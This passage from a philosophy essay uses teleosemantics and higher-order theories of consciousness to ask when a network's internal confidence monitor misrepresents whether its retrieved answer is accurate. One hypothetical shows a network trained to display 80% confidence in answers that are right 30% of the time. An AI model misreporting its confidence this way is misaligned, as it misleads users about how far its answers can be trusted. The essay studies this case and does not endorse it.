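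If M means that R is accurate, firing at "Sydney" is an error however strongly the network holds that answer. If M means only that something is present that sets it off, whether an answer in R or anything else, it can never be wrong. On this second reading, staying off for a weakly held "Canberra" is not a miss, because that answer doesn't set M off.

| Event | M's own input | R holds an answer | R is accurate | Whatever sets M off |
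|---|---|---|---|---|
| M fires at Napoleon, nothing retrieved | correct | false alarm | false alarm | correct |
| M fires at a strongly held "Sydney" | correct | correct | false alarm | correct |
| M stays off at a weakly held "Canberra" | correct | miss | miss | correct |
| A corrupted connection makes M fire at a weakly held "Canberra" | false alarm | correct | correct | correct |

The readings disagree in the same way about a feature that fires at a famous name when the network has retrieved no fact. The firing is correct if it means that the name is familiar or that the network has learned something about the person, but wrong if it means that the network has the fact the user asked for. Even the modest readings leave some room for error. If the question is about a dentist named Michael Jordan, a feature that means "familiar name" fires correctly, but one that means "familiar person"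 does not.

### Faults and changed conditions

M can fire at "Sydney" without anything in the network being broken, because it still compares its input with the threshold as it did in training. Josefa Toribio distinguishes such errors from malfunction, and uses the term "mindless misrepresentation" for errors made by a system that works properly but cannot be held responsible for them.

Shea distinguishes misrepresentation from failure, since either can occur without the other. An animal may represent everything correctly and still fail because something goes wrong in its actions or its surroundings. It may also misrepresent its surroundings and succeed by luck. In the network, M could represent correctly in the "Canberra" case while a fault in the gate blocked the answer. Or M could fire at the Napoleon question and the network could happen to guess the right name, succeeding even though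 M misrepresented R as holding an answer.

Suppose a damaged file changes M's connections so that M fires at everything. On a theory based on selection history, M still has its function but fails to perform it, like a damaged pineal gland. Its signal also keeps its meaning and is sometimes true, because some of the answers it fires at are true. Whether M is broken therefore does not determine whether its signal is true on a given occasion.

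Outside conditions can also be abnormal. For Millikan, normal conditions are those that must hold for a component to do its job in the way that led selection to preserve it. They may be rare, and Papic reports Millikan's example of sperm, very few of which ever fertilise an egg. A component can also succeed in abnormal conditions. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, borrows an example from Millikan in which a chameleon fails to match its background and stands out so badly that a passer-by takes pity and moves it to a surface that it does match. The chameleon ends up hidden by accident. Similarly, if a human reviewer caught "Sydney" and corrected it before it reached the user, the user would get the right answer even though M had been wrong.

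Not every abnormal condition makes a signal false. The gate's successes in training depended on R being true and on the computer carrying out the gate's calculations properly. If the computer fails, conditions are abnormal, but that doesn't make M false. On Millikan's theory, M is false only when R is false, because R's being true is the condition that M's signal has to correspond to.

The inputs may also change after training. Dretske's bacteria have magnets that guide them to safe water, and these send southern bacteria in the opposite direction from northern ones. If someone moves a southern bacterium north, its magnets still work but lead it to its death. On a historical theory, it misrepresents where the safe water is, because its magnets got their function in the south. Similarly, people might use a network mainly to ask about recent events, on which its strongest answers are out of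 date. M could then be wrong almost every time without any change in what it means.

Some other theories base a state's content on the conditions in which the state helps its owner now. On such a theory, M would get a new content as soon as its signal proved useful for something else. Mendelovici (2012) discusses these theories alongside the historical ones in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*.

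### A monitor that is usually wrong

A monitor can also be wrong most of the time while selection is still shaping it, as in Papineau's story of the oversensitive eagle calls. Artiga (2013), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, argues that teleosemantics can accommodate most cases of regular error. One example is the cockroach, which has fine hairs at its rear that respond to moving air. When the air moves fast enough, certain neurons fire and the insect takes evasive action. Most of these alarms are probably false, but by the same reasoning they mean that a predator is near.

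An example with invented numbers shows how this can benefit a cockroach. Suppose it loses 1 unit by running and 100 by being caught, and one gust in 50 comes from a predator that catches any cockroach that stays put. Over 50 gusts, a cockroach that always runs loses 50 units and one that never runs loses 100. Always running is the better policy, although 98% of the alarms are false.

With the losses in the network example, answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds 3/4, so M would not be worth having at anything like that rate of error. If a wrong answer has a loss of w instead of 4, and p is the chance of being right, answering pays when

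w(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/w.

A monitor whose firings are mostly wrong can pay only if this threshold is below one half, so w must be below 2.

Suppose the network retrieves an answer to 600 of 1,000 questions, only 180 of these answers are true, and M fires on all 600. On the other 400 questions, the network retrieves nothing and any guess would be wrong. The table gives the total loss for different values of w.

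| Loss for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Answer when M fires | Never answer | Always answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 2,080 | 1,000 | 3,280 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1,030 | 1,000 | 1,230 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 925 | 1,000 | 1,025 |
| 1 | 0 | 820 | 1,000 | 820 |

When w is 1.25, M lowers the total penalty even though 70% of its firings release a false answer. The 180 true answers each reduce the penalty by 1, and the 420 false ones each add 0.25, or 105 in total, which leaves a net reduction of 75. M is useful when w is between 1 and about 1.43. Above that, the network does better by never answering. When w is exactly 1, the penalty for a wrong answer is no higher than for "I don't know", so always answering does just as well and M contributes nothing.

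Shea accepts that selection or learning can produce a state that occurs whenever a condition might hold. An organism with such a state is often wrong and often acts unnecessarily, even though it is working as it evolved to.

But the same figures fit another description. With w at 1.25, the gate should open when the chance of a right answer is above 20%, and when M fires the chance is 30%. If M means "R has a fair chance of being right", M is working well and is not mostly wrong. The drawback is that M's content then depends on the marking scheme. If the loss for a wrong answer were 4, a 30% chance would not be good enough.

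Shea points to a similar difficulty in decision theory, where people's choices are used to infer how likely they think things are. If someone's choices obey some basic principles, this method can't show that they systematically misjudge probabilities, because different choices would have implied different judgements. Their beliefs can be systematically wrong only if there is further evidence of what they believe, such as what they say.

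The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a creature that represents a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and benefits because it runs faster. Shea replies that if the state guides only fleeing, and the creature's speed is the best one for a predator at 30 feet, then the state means that the predator is 30 feet away. The state could mean 20 feet if it also guided some other behaviour, such as reaching, whose success depends on the distance being 20 feet. Giving the fleeing system a false distance might then be worthwhile, but Shea doubts that such conflicts arise in systems with only one route to behaviour.

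A network could acquire a second route for using M's signal. Suppose that the signal is a number between 0 and 1, and that training with the original losses shapes both a gate that opens above 0.75 and a mechanism that writes the number as a confidence percentage. The developers then freeze both and train only M, with a loss of 1.25 for a wrong answer. M can lower the loss by sending 0.8 whenever the chance of being right is above 0.2. The network will then show users 80% confidence in answers that are right 30% of the time. We have a reason to call M's signal false, given the history of the confidence mechanism, but also a reason to call it correct, given the recent history of the gate.

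### Getting things wrong in the same way every time

Mendelovici argues that historical theories still rule out an important kind of error, reliable misrepresentation, or getting things wrong in the same way every time. A college admission test might give each student about the same score every time but measure parents' income instead of aptitude. Similarly, if nothing is really coloured, every experience of red is false, but these experiences still help people find a red car in a car park because they are false in the same way each time.

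Suppose a state represents P but reliably occurs with a different property, Q. That reliability makes the state useful, and it would have been equally useful to ancestors in the same surroundings. Selection would then have preserved the state because it occurs with Q, so on a historical theory it represents Q and is correct. The theory can allow the state to be reliably wrong only if the surroundings have changed, and even then only temporarily, since further selection would make Q its content. According to Mendelovici, these theories allow a state to be false only when something else has also gone wrong.

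Artiga replies that temporary errors can last a long time. A toad that grows up in a laboratory and sees only nutritious pellets misrepresents them all its life, and a population may go for centuries before evolution changes what its states mean. Artiga agrees that the theory excludes a state that is always wrong about P and that selection preserved because it went with Q. But Artiga thinks this restates the theory, since any theory that gives sufficient conditions for something excludes cases that meet those conditions without being that thing. In the later paper, Mendelovici accepts Artiga's suggestion that the term should cover only states that are never true, which leaves out the cockroach's alarms.

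The exception for changed surroundings matters more for networks than for toads. A network with fixed connections undergoes no further selection, so M could go on misrepresenting out-of-date answers for as long as people use the network. But a company might keep and copy a model because users like its confident answers. If that counts as selection, M's content could change even though its connections stay the same.

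In the kind of case Mendelovici has in mind, M would be wrong throughout training too. Suppose all 600 answers were popular myths and the answer key contained the same myths. Every firing would have lowered the loss, and every answer the gate released would have been false. If the lower loss fixes M's content, M means something like "the marker will accept R", and it was right every time. Mendelovici thinks a theory of representation should not settle in advance whether such a state misrepresents.

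The dispute is partly about what other evidence there could be. Mendelovici thinks that we have some access to the contents of our own experiences before we have any theory of them, and Papic traces the disagreement with Artiga to this assumption. Nobody has that kind of access to M. But Mendelovici also appeals to behaviour. People can recognise a dictionary in the dark by its weight, yet may wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the moon. One explanation is that they represent heaviness as a property of the book itself, when it really depends on the earth's gravity. They would make this error reliably enough to recognise the book by its weight, but the same error would lead them to the wrong inference about the moon.

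A network could show a similar pattern. Suppose M sorts questions well, but when it fires, the network also does not look up the answer, or treats a conflicting source as mistaken. Those responses make sense only if R is true, so they would be some evidence that M represents truth and is always wrong. A historical theorist would want to know whether training ever favoured those responses. The simple gate provides no evidence of this kind.

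Mendelovici also objects that historical theories make it too easy to discover what exists. If such a theory is true, the usefulness of experiences of red would be enough to show that red things exist or once existed. Artiga replies that scientists already reason this way. For example, critics of the idea that mammals evolved a fear of spiders point out that only 0.1% of spider species are poisonous, which assumes that the fear would have evolved only if there had been enough dangerous spiders. The corresponding inference for M seems harmless. If M means that R is true, then some of the network's answers in training were true.

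### Monitors without a target

Philosophers of consciousness have argued about similar errors. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious because the person has a representation of being in it. In David Rosenthal's version, this representation is a thought, usually an unconscious one. *Quotational higher-order thought theory* (Coleman, 2015) gives the example of someone looking at a red London bus, who has a visual state of a red bus and a thought that represents that state. Because the thought is separate from the visual state, it could represent that state as being of a blue bus, or occur when there is no such state. What would the person experience in either case?

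Neander raised this problem, and Levine raised a similar one. If the person experiences what the visual state represents, the thought seems to have no purpose. If the person experiences what the thought represents, the visual state seems to contribute nothing, although the theory was meant to explain how that state becomes conscious. Picciuto (2011), in *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought*, uses Neander's phrase "division of phenomenal labor" for the idea that the first-order state supplies the sensory quality and the higher-order state makes the person consciously experience it. When the two states disagree, the higher-order state seems to supply the quality as well.

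Rosenthal accepts that the thought determines the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* reports one of his examples, in which dental patients seem to feel pain although the relevant nerves are dead. Fear and the drill's noise and vibration apparently make them think they are in pain. A critic can reply that they are vividly imagining pain, or that expecting pain produces a real first-order pain. William Lycan, who defended a version of the theory that uses inner perceptions instead of thoughts, also allowed monitoring states without a target but thought they might be rare.

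Ned Block argued that Rosenthal's theory is incoherent. The theory seems to hold that a suitable higher-order thought is sufficient for a conscious state, and that a state must be the object of such a thought to be conscious. If the thought has no target, there is a conscious state by the first claim, but no state that is the object of a thought, as the second requires. Coleman defends Rosenthal on the grounds that the theory requires a higher-order thought only to make an already existing sensory state conscious. Block's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that pain is awful, and it would be mysterious if merely thinking that one is in pain had all the effects of pain.

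Other defenders of higher-order theories change the theory. Rocco Gennaro holds that a conscious state exists only if both the higher-order thought and its target are present. Jacob Berger treats consciousness as a property of persons, not of their states. Gottlieb, in *On Ambitious Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, argues that the higher-order state is itself the conscious state, in the sense that there is something it is like for the person because they are in that state. Defenders then need not say that a missing state is conscious.

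The dispute is over what a person would experience if a monitoring state had no target. Most participants accept that this can happen, and it does when M fires at the Napoleon question. For M, the question is what the network does, which depends on the mechanism that uses M. The gate's output depends on both M and R, so if M fires when R is empty, the gate opens and lets out a guess. This resembles Block's point about pain, since M can open the gate but can't supply an answer. By contrast, a mechanism that writes "I remember this one" whenever M fires would behave the same way whether or not R held anything.

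Coleman's analogy fits that mechanism well. Suppose someone presses a rabbit-shaped figure into a sheet of blue velvet from below, and you see the rabbit's shape in the velvet. If the person removes the figure and the velvet is stiff enough to hold its shape, you see exactly what you saw before, so you never saw the figure itself. Coleman concludes that on Rosenthal's theory people are never really conscious of their sensory states, only of what their higher-order thoughts make of them. This objection to a theory of consciousness doesn't rule out representing a hidden state. Just as you can learn from the velvet that there is a figure underneath, M can represent an R that the writing mechanism never reaches directly.

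### Building the target into the monitor

One way to prevent monitors from losing their targets is to make the target part of the monitor. A state that simply represented itself would do this, but Coleman reports Uriah Kriegel's objection that if representing something depends on being caused by it, a state can't represent itself, because nothing causes itself. Picciuto proposes a structure like quotation. In the sentence 'The word "Canberra" has eight letters', the expression in quotation marks refers to the word by containing it, so it can't lack a target or pick out the wrong word. On Picciuto's theory, a conscious state consists of a perceptual state and a concept, such as the concept of experience, that quotes it. On Coleman's similar theory, the monitoring state makes contact with its target by embedding it rather than by representing it.

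Neither writes about artificial networks, but training could produce something similar. Let r be the activation vector that carries R, and let m be M's signal. In one arrangement, M adds a fixed vector t as a tag, so later layers receive

r + mt.

If r is zero, they still receive mt, a tag that applies to nothing. In another arrangement, M multiplies r, so later layers receive

m × r.

If r is zero, the product is zero whatever M does. M's signal therefore reaches its consumers only as a stronger or weaker version of R, so it can't occur without its target or be paired with the wrong one.

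This guarantees only that a pattern is present, not that it holds an answer. Activation vectors are almost never exactly zero, so when the network has retrieved nothing, r is usually some pattern that doesn't hold an answer, and M can still pass it on. Similarly, one can put quotation marks around "Cxnbrra", which means nothing.

A monitor that can't miss its target may still represent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that there may be exceptions to the rule that whatever represents can also misrepresent. The sentence "This sentence is in English" is true whenever someone writes it, yet it is clearly meaningful. Its predicate, "is in English", can still be false of other sentences, such as French ones. Similarly, a monitor that quotes R could represent something if its signal also classified R, for example as reliable. Firing at "Sydney" might then misclassify R, although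 there would be no doubt that R was the state being classified. If M only passed R on without classifying it, M could not be wrong. It would be part of the mechanism that carries R, like a wire or an amplifier, and not a representation of R.

The multiplying arrangement makes it hard for M to classify R, because the consumers can't separate M's contribution from R's own strength. They receive 4 if R has a strength of 8 and M halves it, and also if R has a strength of 4 and M leaves it unchanged. A separate tag would let them tell these cases apart, but it can also occur when R is empty.
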